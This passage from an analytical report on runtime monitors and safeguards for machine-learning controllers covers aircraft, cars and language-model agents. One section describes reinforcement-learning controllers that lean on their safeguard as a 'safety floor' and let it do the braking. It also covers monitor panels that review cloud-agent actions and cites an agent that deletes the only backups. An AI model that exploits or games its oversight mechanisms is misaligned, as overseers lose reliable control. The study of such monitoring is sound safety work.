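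Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three related measures for a network that finds the runway in landing images. Safety gain covers the dangerous images that the monitor filters out, residual hazard covers those it lets through, and availability cost covers the safe images it wrongly rejects. They treat an image as dangerous if the network misses the runway or reports one where there is none. A box around the right runway also counts as an error unless the area it shares with the true box is at least 70 per cent of the area the two cover together. This is a strict test of accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish a box that would lead the aircraft off the runway from one that is merely too big.

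The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and has a monitor on its inputs. If a monitor in such a system discards a correct detection, the car doesn't brake for a real person. If it accepts a false one, the car brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind may hit it. A false alarm on the runway stops the aircraft, whereas a false alarm in the braking system removes the protection, so a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one system may not be tolerable for the other.

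### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Most early research on trust monitors tested whether they could recognise out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked whether even perfect detection would make a system safe. They used two image-recognition networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Because they had assembled the sets themselves, they knew which images were unfamiliar and could simulate a perfect detector. They then counted how many of the networks' wrong answers it would reject.

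The easiest case for the detector was a picture of something the network had no label for, such as a frog shown to a network with labels only for cats and dogs. The network is always wrong about these pictures, so the detector should always reject them. But the perfect detector still typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With blurred, pixelated or brightened images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a network was right about 94 per cent of the time on the original images, 80 per cent after slight brightening, 55 per cent after more and 38 per cent at the strongest setting. No obvious level of brightening separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

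The 7 per cent figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because the tests included whole datasets of unfamiliar images. If only 100 of 100,000 runway images showed something new, and the network was wrong about all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, it would make 1,099 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 100 of them, or 9 per cent. As the maker's training data improves, unfamiliar images become rarer and such a detector can catch a smaller share of the errors.

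Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the test. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of internal network values that the training images produce and rejects anything outside that range. It was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images. Removing the training images that the network got wrong raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent. Even then, about a third of the answers it rejected were correct.

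For the other five monitors, the team used the best threshold for each test, which nobody would know before deployment. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examines the choice of threshold and likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. A certifier should ask which data the maker used to set the threshold and not accept a result measured on the same data.

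More recent work keeps both ideas and gives them different jobs. Dario and colleagues distinguish three monitors:

- A domain monitor checks stated operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and attitude, often with other sensors. It usually follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the image with the training images before the network processes it.
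- A model-error monitor examines the network's internal values or outputs for signs that it has made a mistake.

Their landing experiment shows why one of these monitors cannot replace another. They took 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways and made 15 altered versions of each, adding fog, blur, noise or brightness at three strengths. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a domain monitor that checks only those values cannot detect any of the alterations. Their unfamiliar-input monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. If it rejects the most extreme 1 per cent of training values for each property, it will also reject up to 4 per cent of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that could mean an alarm every two and a half seconds.

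The same study contains two checks that an auditor could copy. Before training, the team removed images that fell outside the stated operating conditions, which left 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set, or 64 per cent. They also kept all images of each runway in the same set when they split the data. Images of one runway are so alike that dividing them between the training and validation sets would have made the network look better than it was.

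*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on the network's internal values. Researchers identify the internal features on which the final stage of the network relies, and the monitor discards the estimate for any image in which those features are absent. The method is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident estimate even though the network has detected nothing relevant in them. It would not catch cases where the right features are present but the network still calculates the wrong distance. The maker would also need separate evidence that the list of features is right.

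### Flight tests of a domain monitor

The German Aerospace Center tested a domain monitor in real flights. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on the landing pad. In the tests, a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. The team specified that the detection network should work inside a fixed area, at heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds of up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. They based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

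Over twelve flights in October 2022, the drone recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 figures in them by hand.

| | All images | Images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of figures that the network found | 51 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Share of its detections that were real | 74 per cent | 96 per cent |

The network's results also allow a rough estimate of the monitor's performance. The network found about 349 figures and missed 335. If it found 87 per cent of the figures within the limits, there were at most 401 there, and it missed at most 52 of them. The monitor would therefore have rejected the images containing at least 283 of the 335 missed figures, or 84 per cent. The published results do not include the number of correct detections it would also have rejected.

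The 84 per cent depends heavily on the flight plan. In six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke the limits, such as by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. A commercial operator would seldom do that, so most of its misses would occur within the limits, where the network overlooked 13 per cent of the figures and the domain monitor has no effect. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and take repeated images, since the network can process 15 a second. If misses were independent, the network would miss the same person in five consecutive images about once in 27,000 times. But they may not be independent, because someone in grey clothes on grey concrete may be just as hard to see in the fifth image as in the first.

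For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 for every blurred image and at least 0.1 for every normal one. Any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image in this test without a false alarm. Three layers of tape imitate a severe fault, though, and a light smear or a few raindrops might produce values between 0.01 and 0.1.

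The monitor added warnings to a video that an operator watched on the ground. It was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights provide no evidence about how quickly the aircraft would abandon a landing. The team notes that false detections could be dangerous as well as inconvenient, for instance if they turn an air taxi away from one pad after another until it has no alternatives left.

### Centreline tracking at NASA and Collins Aerospace

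In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied the runway task at NASA. Their software runs the aircraft down a simulated runway, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next run. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds the boundary efficiently, but the share of failures in these runs is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in service. Each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time.

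One network had trained only on images taken at 9:00. It worked acceptably in the morning and better around noon, but after 14:00 the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the system effectively stopped working. He and Schumann used this result to set a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. A certifier should ask about the last half hour of that period, when performance had already begun to drop. The time of day is also a poor substitute for the position of the sun, which is much lower at 14:00 in December than in June.

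Their monitor checks about thirty rules of this sort. The estimates must not jump or freeze, the lens must be clear, and the aircraft must not weave. Some rules determine which of two networks is used. One performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the image, so the monitor switches to the other when it detects dirt there.

The example rule is sensible, but it can give less protection than it appears to. It lets the aircraft stay near the right-hand edge, pointing further right, for ten seconds before counting a violation. At 25 knots and 3 degrees, the aircraft moves 6.7 metres sideways in that time, which is most of the margin in the earlier braking example. The rule also takes the aircraft's position and heading from the network's own output, so it never triggers if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline. A satellite position is available to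 the monitor, but He and Schumann do not treat it as verified.

The monitor in this study tolerates short dropouts because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. The study reports no missed-detection or false-alarm rates, so nobody can judge from it whether the tolerance is too generous.

The Collins Aerospace trials have the same limitation. Cofer shows the safeguard keeping the aircraft safe with two networks that were deliberately trained badly. Two successes out of two are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a safeguard that fails in up to 78 per cent of such cases. His slides also show that a limit monitor needs measuring. The satellite monitor calculates the aircraft's offset by adding up velocity readings over time, so a constant error of 0.05 metres per second would make the offset wrong by 3 metres after a minute. The design corrects for this by resetting the position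 from the conventional vision monitor when that monitor has a good view of the line.

None of these results comes close to the requirement in the earlier example, where the safeguard was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The experiments suggest that trust monitors miss at least several per cent of errors. A trust monitor is therefore more useful as an extra layer in front of a limit monitor. If it catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors early enough to slow the aircraft, the limit monitor has to handle only a tenth as many demands. The maker can claim that reduction only if it measured the 90 per cent on errors like those that occur in service.

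### Controllers trained with the safeguard switched on

Developers who train a controller by reinforcement learning may keep the safeguard active during training so that the controller cannot damage anything while it learns. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects the finished controller. They trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested each with the safeguard on and off.

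The table gives average results for one version of the docking task. The spacecraft must arrive slowly enough to dock and stay under a speed limit that falls as it approaches. In this version, the safeguard predicts whether its backup controller could still keep the spacecraft within the limits, and takes over if not. Interventions are the number of time steps, out of at most 1,000 per attempt, on which the safeguard overrode the controller.

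| How the controller trained | Success with safeguard | Success without | Interventions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 |
| No safeguard, penalty for breaking limits | 91% | 93% | 0.6 |
| Safeguard on, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 |
| Safeguard on, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 |

Controllers trained with the safeguard but without a penalty docked 92 per cent of the time with the safeguard on, and only 34 per cent of the time with it off. They had no reason to learn to slow down, because the safeguard did it for them. That may not fully explain the gap, since the controllers in the first row trained without a safeguard and also did far better with one. The clearest difference between good and bad controllers in this table is the penalty for breaking limits during training without a safeguard.

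Dependence did not always develop. In the pendulum task, controllers that trained with the safeguard, with or without a penalty, did equally well once the team switched it off. Controllers that learned from records in which the safeguard's corrections replaced their own choices did become dependent. Without the safeguard, they kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of the 200 steps. In the docking task, dependence varied with the random numbers used to start training and with the design of the safeguard. When the safeguard used a safe region worked out in advance, controllers that trained with it and paid a penalty needed only about one intervention per attempt and docked equally well without it. Controllers that trained with that safeguard but without a penalty docked almost as well with it off (83 per cent) as with it on (85 per cent), but they needed 242 interventions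 when it was on, which a maker that reported only success rates would have hidden.

The higher demand rate is the important consequence for a certifier, because the safeguard must then fail on a smaller share of demands. In the table, the controllers that trained with the safeguard and no penalty needed about 225 times as many interventions as those that trained without it and paid a penalty. One demand can last for many steps, so the ratio between the demand rates may be smaller. But if retraining raised a controller's demand rate by that factor, from one per 100,000 hours to one per 444 hours, the safeguard could fail on no more than one demand in about 2.3 million, instead of one in 10,000.

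The situations the safeguard must handle may also become harder. A controller that relies on it may regularly approach the edge of the recoverable set at speed, so tests based on an earlier controller's occasional mistakes would no longer be representative.

Some researchers regard this reliance as an advantage. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that choose how long to wait before their next command, and they need fewer commands if they train with a safeguard. Training without the safeguard shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, depending on the task. The paper describes the safeguard as a safety floor that the learned controller can exploit. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the safeguard overrode the learned controller on 80.6 per cent of steps in the pendulum task, so a conventional controller did most of the balancing and the learned one contributed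 little.

The runway network was trained on labelled images, so it could not have picked up this habit. A maker that trains the steering by trial and error should tell the certifier whether the safeguard was active during training and what penalty each intervention carried. For each version of the controller, the maker should also count the interventions and run the controller in a simulator with the safeguard off.

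### Rule checks around language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or making a payment, and carries them out through other software. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small programming language for writing rules that constrain such agents. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm. The developers applied AgentSpec to agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles.

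A rule like this is a limit monitor, and it can be just as dependable for a quantity such as an amount of money. But it catches only the problems its author thought of, so a payment to the wrong person goes through if it is below the limit.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measured how much fixed rules miss when agents manage cloud computing systems. They wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent proposes a change, and kept most of them for the final test. They labelled 310 scenarios as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. The fixed rules blocked changes such as deleting a storage volume with no backup label. He and Yu compared these rules with review by language models, including a panel that votes on each change. The panel's models come from different families, and each has a role, such as database administrator or security auditor. Some roles can veto a change.

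| Check on the proposed change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The rules missed about a third of the unsafe changes because the requests alone did not show the danger. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent needs to free disk space and finds a folder of "active" backups. It misreads the word and deletes the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so it breaks none of the fixed rules.

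The panel did far better, but 0.3 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, and those trials were 120 unsafe scenarios repeated five times. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score on 120 different scenarios would support only a miss rate below 2.5 per cent. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, so real incidents may be more varied. In their simulation, a panel whose members' errors were completely correlated approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes. The single-model panel used only a small, fast model, so its poor result may be partly due to the model's quality rather than the lack of diversity.

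The 34.7 per cent figure for the fixed rules is also puzzling, because it does not correspond to a whole number of the 120 unsafe scenarios. Approving 41 would give 34.2 per cent, and approving 42 would give 35.0. Averaging over repeated runs would not explain the figure, since fixed rules give the same answer every time. The difference is too small to affect the comparison, but it is a good reason for a certifier to ask for the raw counts.

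After the panel votes, a conventional program checks the votes and signatures before it lets the change through. Engineers can verify that program in the usual way. It ensures that the vote took place and met the required threshold, but how likely the panel is to judge a change correctly has to be estimated statistically.

A safe state is much harder to define for a software agent than for an aircraft on a runway. The aircraft's offset, heading and speed are enough to calculate whether it can still stop in time. Whether deleting a folder is safe may depend on whether another copy exists, whether that copy works and who will need it next month. He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios but could not give 40 of them a clear label. One involves changing a database password when nobody knows whether the programs that use it are ready. They left these 40 out of the main results, but an agent in service would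 face such cases too.

The fallback is also less certain. When He and Yu's system rejects a change, it leaves everything as it was, which is safe only if the problem can wait. If a disk is about to fill up, rejecting a bad clean-up still leaves the database close to failure. An agent that stops halfway through moving data between two systems may leave both unusable. The panel's typical review time of 1.5 to 4 seconds would rarely matter for cloud maintenance but would be far too slow for steering.

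Checking actions one at a time can fail even when the monitor judges each one correctly. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review plans for mobile networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. One controller might claim more capacity to speed up traffic while another switches capacity off to save energy. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they degrade the service. Current methods for resolving such conflicts mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has dropped.

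Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approved decision and checking the decision again when one of them changes. For example, if an energy controller shuts down a transmitter because traffic is light, a rise in traffic would trigger a new check. This works only if someone lists the assumptions correctly, a task much like listing a network's operating conditions. Belter and Głąbowski count experimental evaluation among the open challenges, so there are no missed-detection or false-alarm rates yet.

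## Service records, logs and changes after approval

When a certifier approves an AI controller, the maker's figures for how often the controller will err and how well the safeguard will respond are still predictions. They can be tested in service if the aircraft records enough data and someone compares the data with the predictions. The longest relevant service record comes from a safeguard that overrides human pilots.

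### Collision avoidance on the F-16

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. It stops pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which happens mostly when they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller. Nagarajan and colleagues mention that an appendix to F3269 uses the system as an example.

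Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how it works. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positions and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the fallback rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The designers ranked its requirements in this order:

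1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the last priority because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering with false alarms, and then they lose all its protection, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions. Because of the first priority, the system disables itself when it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, since a pull-up based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

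Flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 for recoveries like those in the tests. The flights averaged 16 recoveries each, so the test pilots must have triggered nearly all of them on purpose.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (*Auto GCAS*). The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same count in December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had predicted that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

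Deciding what counts as a save takes some investigation. Shapiro describes an instructor who watched a student's jet pull out of a dive and did not know whether the student or the system had done it. Only the recording from the cockpit display showed which. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two saves in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

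The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years. Other F-16 losses are harder to classify, such as a fatal crash in April 2018 that the U.S. Air Force investigated. A display pilot stopped controlling his aircraft during a descending half-loop, when he was about 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at 38,500 feet a minute. At that rate, the aircraft took about two seconds to reach 2,300 feet, below which, according to the Air Force's dive procedures, recovery was impossible. To count this crash for or against Auto GCAS, an auditor would need to know whether the aircraft had the system, whether it was switched on, and whether it could have acted within two seconds.

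Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes a December 2023 crash in South Korea to the failure of a combined satellite and inertial navigation unit, which left the pilot without the main instruments in bad weather. Whether or not that aircraft carried Auto GCAS, such a failure could disorient the pilot and deprive the safeguard of its position data at the same time.

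The count of saves also lacks a denominator, and Shapiro shows how much that can matter. The system already worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data left out flying hours. Once he added them, he could see that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

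### When the pilot is an AI

Twelve successes out of twelve would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of 22 per cent on real demands. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal crashes of this kind, which implies a failure rate of 2 per cent.

A system that fails one time in 50 can still save many pilots because pilots seldom need it. As a rough guess, suppose 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year for 12 years, or 1.44 million hours in total, and needed saving about once every 120,000 hours. With that failure rate, an aircraft would hit the ground about once in 6 million hours. With the same system, an AI pilot that needed saving once every 1,000 hours would hit the ground about once in 50,000 hours.

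The order of priorities also suits a human pilot better than a network. When Auto GCAS disables itself, a trained pilot is still flying. If the runway aircraft's monitor disabled itself, the network would be in sole control, so losing the monitor has to trigger the fallback. Braking is a good fallback because it needs little information. A fighter close to the ground with no reliable attitude data has no equally simple fallback.

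Pilots can override Auto GCAS if it activates wrongly. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored report on adapting the system for small civil aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) would require a manual disconnect for the same reason. An AI controller can't be given a disconnect, because an untrusted controller could then override its own monitor, so false activations that a pilot would have cancelled run to completion.

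LeClair and colleagues also argue that regulators could accept a small chance of the system causing an accident, because it acts when a fatal crash is otherwise likely. This argument is reasonable for an aircraft already approved to fly with a pilot and without the system. It doesn't apply to an AI controller that nobody would approve without its safeguard, because there is no accepted level of risk for the safeguard to improve on.

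The flight trial was too short to establish much about false activations. The experimental system flew 53 times for 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents, and the trial also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The team describes the rate of false activations as low. But even if none had occurred, 61.3 hours would only support a rate below one per 20 hours.

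### Learned controllers in a real fighter

The US Air Force tests learned controllers in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

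Later flights have moved closer to operational use. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights in April 2026. Earlier tests relied more on simulated targets, but in these flights an infrared sensor tracked the real jet and passed live data to the AI. A parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first flight, in July, of a standard F-16 with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The engineers added the kit without changing the aircraft's core software.

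These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres, but they provide much less evidence about the safeguard. Even if all 27 intercepts were free of safety problems, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 10 per cent. A certifier would learn more from how many times the safety rules or the pilot intervened and how close the aircraft came to its limits.

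The safety pilot also affects the record. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a human pilot as the usual catch-all fallback in tests of autonomous vehicles. A cautious pilot who disengages the AI early prevents a demand from reaching the automatic safeguard, so an empty safeguard log may give false reassurance. The test team should replay each disengagement in a simulator to find out what would have happened without the pilot.

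### What the aircraft should record

The EU AI Act requires logging only in general terms, so the maker and certifier have to agree on what the log must contain. For the runway aircraft, an auditor would need at least the following.

| Record | Details to store | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Every switch to the fallback | Cause, speed, offset, heading, network's estimate, outcome | Measures the demand rate and the kinds of demand |
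| Near-threshold events | Smallest margin before the monitor would have acted | Gives early warning of more demands |
| False alarms | Sensor data before and after each needless halt | Measures the harm and delay the monitor causes |
| Periods with the monitor unavailable | Start, end, cause, and what the aircraft did meanwhile | Shows how much taxiing had no protection |
| Software versions | Exact versions of the network, monitor and other software | Assigns each hour and event to the right version |
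| Time outside the operational design domain | Which condition was broken, for how long, and who or what noticed | Tests whether the limits on use work |

The aircraft also has to log its taxiing hours, divided by lighting, weather and runway. Without them, ten halts at night could mean anything.

False alarms take the most work to identify. After the monitor halts the aircraft, nobody knows for certain whether the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. Engineers can replay the recorded images and positions in a simulator with the network still steering, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. The log should therefore keep the raw sensor data for each halt along with the monitor's output.

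A missed detection may leave no entry in the log. If the monitor wrongly places the aircraft near the centreline, it records an uneventful taxi. To find such cases, the maker has to compare the log with a position source that the monitor does not use, such as airport surveillance radar or cameras beside the runway. Time outside the permitted conditions may also go unrecorded, because an aircraft that cannot detect ice will not log any. The airport's inspection and weather records can supply some of the missing information.

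Even short periods without a monitor can push the failure rate past its limit. Suppose the safeguard is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but the monitor is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of taxiing time and the aircraft keeps moving. If demands are equally likely at any time, one in 1,000 will occur with no monitor, which is ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, an aircraft that taxis for 2,000 hours a year could taxi without its monitor for only 12 minutes a year, even if the safeguard never failed in any other way.

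### Connecting the records to the safety argument

A large log is of little use unless someone has decided which entries would undermine the approval. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a measurement and a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the assurance case. The aircraft's average distance from the centreline measures how well it steers, but it becomes a safety performance indicator only if the maker sets a threshold and states which claim would be in doubt above it.

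If the network creates at most one demand per 100,000 hours, as claimed, a fleet of 50 aircraft that each taxi for 2,000 hours a year should have at most about one demand a year. At that rate, four or more demands would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of years, so four is a sensible threshold. However, if the true rate were five times the claimed one, the fleet would have about a one in four chance of staying below the threshold in a given year.

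Near-threshold events give a faster warning because they are more common. If an aircraft normally comes within a metre of the trigger threshold once every 1,000 hours, the fleet has about eight such events a month. A fivefold increase to about 42 would be obvious. This indicator works for a network that gradually steers less accurately, but it may give no warning if the network suddenly follows the wrong painted line.

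Service data can do little to confirm the safeguard's own failure rate. At one demand a year, the fleet would need 30,000 years without a failure to support a rate of one in 10,000. The evidence for that rate must still come from proof and deliberate testing, although failures in service could show that the rate is higher than claimed.

A dynamic assurance case is one that the maker revises as operating data arrive, sometimes automatically. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, the source of the wet-runway accident scenario, links safety indicators to a risk model of taxiing, so new measurements change the estimated risk. In the earlier safety argument, 10⁻⁵ demands per hour and a safeguard failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand gave 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per hour. If the logs show three times as many demands, the estimate rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, above the limit. The maker might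 then stop night operations until engineers find the cause.

Recalculating the risk does not reveal hazards that the model leaves out. If the original analysis overlooked aircraft stopping in the path of landing traffic, no indicator will track it, and the estimated risk will stay low however often it happens. It also seems sensible to tighten operating limits automatically in response to the data but to require a person to approve any relaxation, since several months with few incidents may only reflect good weather.

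### Replacing the network after approval

Runtime assurance is attractive partly because the maker may be able to improve the AI controller without repeating the whole certification. Nagarajan and colleagues list minimising changes to the certification among the goals of F3269, which still leaves room for some changes. The proof about the fallback supports this goal, because it holds whatever the AI controller does. But the accident rate could still change, because it depends on how often the new controller creates demands and what kind they are.

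Suppose the runway aircraft places two kinds of demand on its safeguard: slow drifts towards the edge and sharp turns. In tests, the safeguard fails on one slow drift in 20,000 and one sharp turn in 2,000 (invented numbers). Sharp turns leave less time, so a late sensor reading or slow brake valve is more likely to matter. The maker then retrains the network to handle worn paint. The new version drifts much less, but it occasionally mistakes a taxiway line for the centreline and turns towards it.

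| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drifts per million hours | 9 | 1 |
| Sharp turns per million hours | 1 | 4 |
| All demands per million hours | 10 | 5 |
| Accidents per billion hours | 0.95 | 2.05 |

The new network creates half as many demands but causes more than twice as many accidents. The aircraft now exceeds the limit of one accident per billion hours, even though the safeguard is unchanged and its proof is still valid. If the maker reported only the total number of demands, the update would look like an improvement.

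Because the maker tested the two kinds of demand separately, it can calculate the new accident rate without testing the safeguard again. If it had kept only the old average of about one failure in 10,500 demands, it would have predicted 0.48 accidents per billion hours. A kind of demand that the old network never created would still need new tests.

| Evidence | What to do when the network changes |
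|---|---|
| Proof and tests of the fallback | Keep them if the aircraft, its speed limit and its permitted steering rate stay the same |
| Safeguard failure rates | Keep those for kinds of demand already tested, apply them to the new mix, and test any new kind |
| Demand rate | Measure it again for each kind of demand |
| Training data and model tests | Renew them for the new version |
| Monitors that judge the network's inputs or outputs | Set their thresholds again and measure new missed-detection and false-alarm rates |
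| Timing and separation | Check them again if the new network uses more of any shared processor, memory or power supply |
| Safety performance indicators | Start a new count for the new version |

The demand rate takes the longest to renew, but engineers can speed this up by running the new network on old recordings. At ten images a second, 300,000 hours of taxiing produce 10.8 billion images. If one processor handles 1,000 images a second, 100 processors could process them all in 30 hours. Engineers would then compare the network's estimates with the recorded positions and look for large errors, leaving out any images used for retraining.

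Replay is seriously limited because the recordings show only what the camera saw while the old network was steering. A small error by the new network would move the aircraft, which would change the next image and perhaps make the next error larger. The maker needs to study that effect in a simulator, then release the new network on only a few aircraft at low speed. Running the new network in the background on aircraft in service adds fresh images but has the same limitation.

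When the monitor's own software changes, the maker must repeat any proof and tests that the change could affect, because everyone has to trust the monitor. Such changes are likely even after a successful test programme. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that after Auto GCAS had saved four pilots, the squadron that tested it before its introduction was still testing fixes for problems found in service.

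## What accident investigations show about safeguards

Accident investigators can read documents that makers rarely publish, including internal safety assessments, software revision histories and second-by-second logs. From these they can often tell which claim about a safeguard was false and which document would have shown this in time. The investigations of accidents involving an Uber test car in 2018, the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 are useful because each safeguard failed in a different way. The Boeing safeguard involved no AI, but it is the clearest case of a safeguard that caused the harm itself.

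### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she was looking down. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

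| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Her class switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, and each switch discards the record of her movement |
| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle, at first with no predicted movement |
| 1.5 | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
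| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a fatal impact milder, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

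Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Braking immediately under that limit would still have produced an impact at 30 to 35 miles an hour. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second squared for each second, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles an hour. A certifier would therefore have needed to examine the braking limit as well as the delay.

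The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what the factory system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because its braking gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

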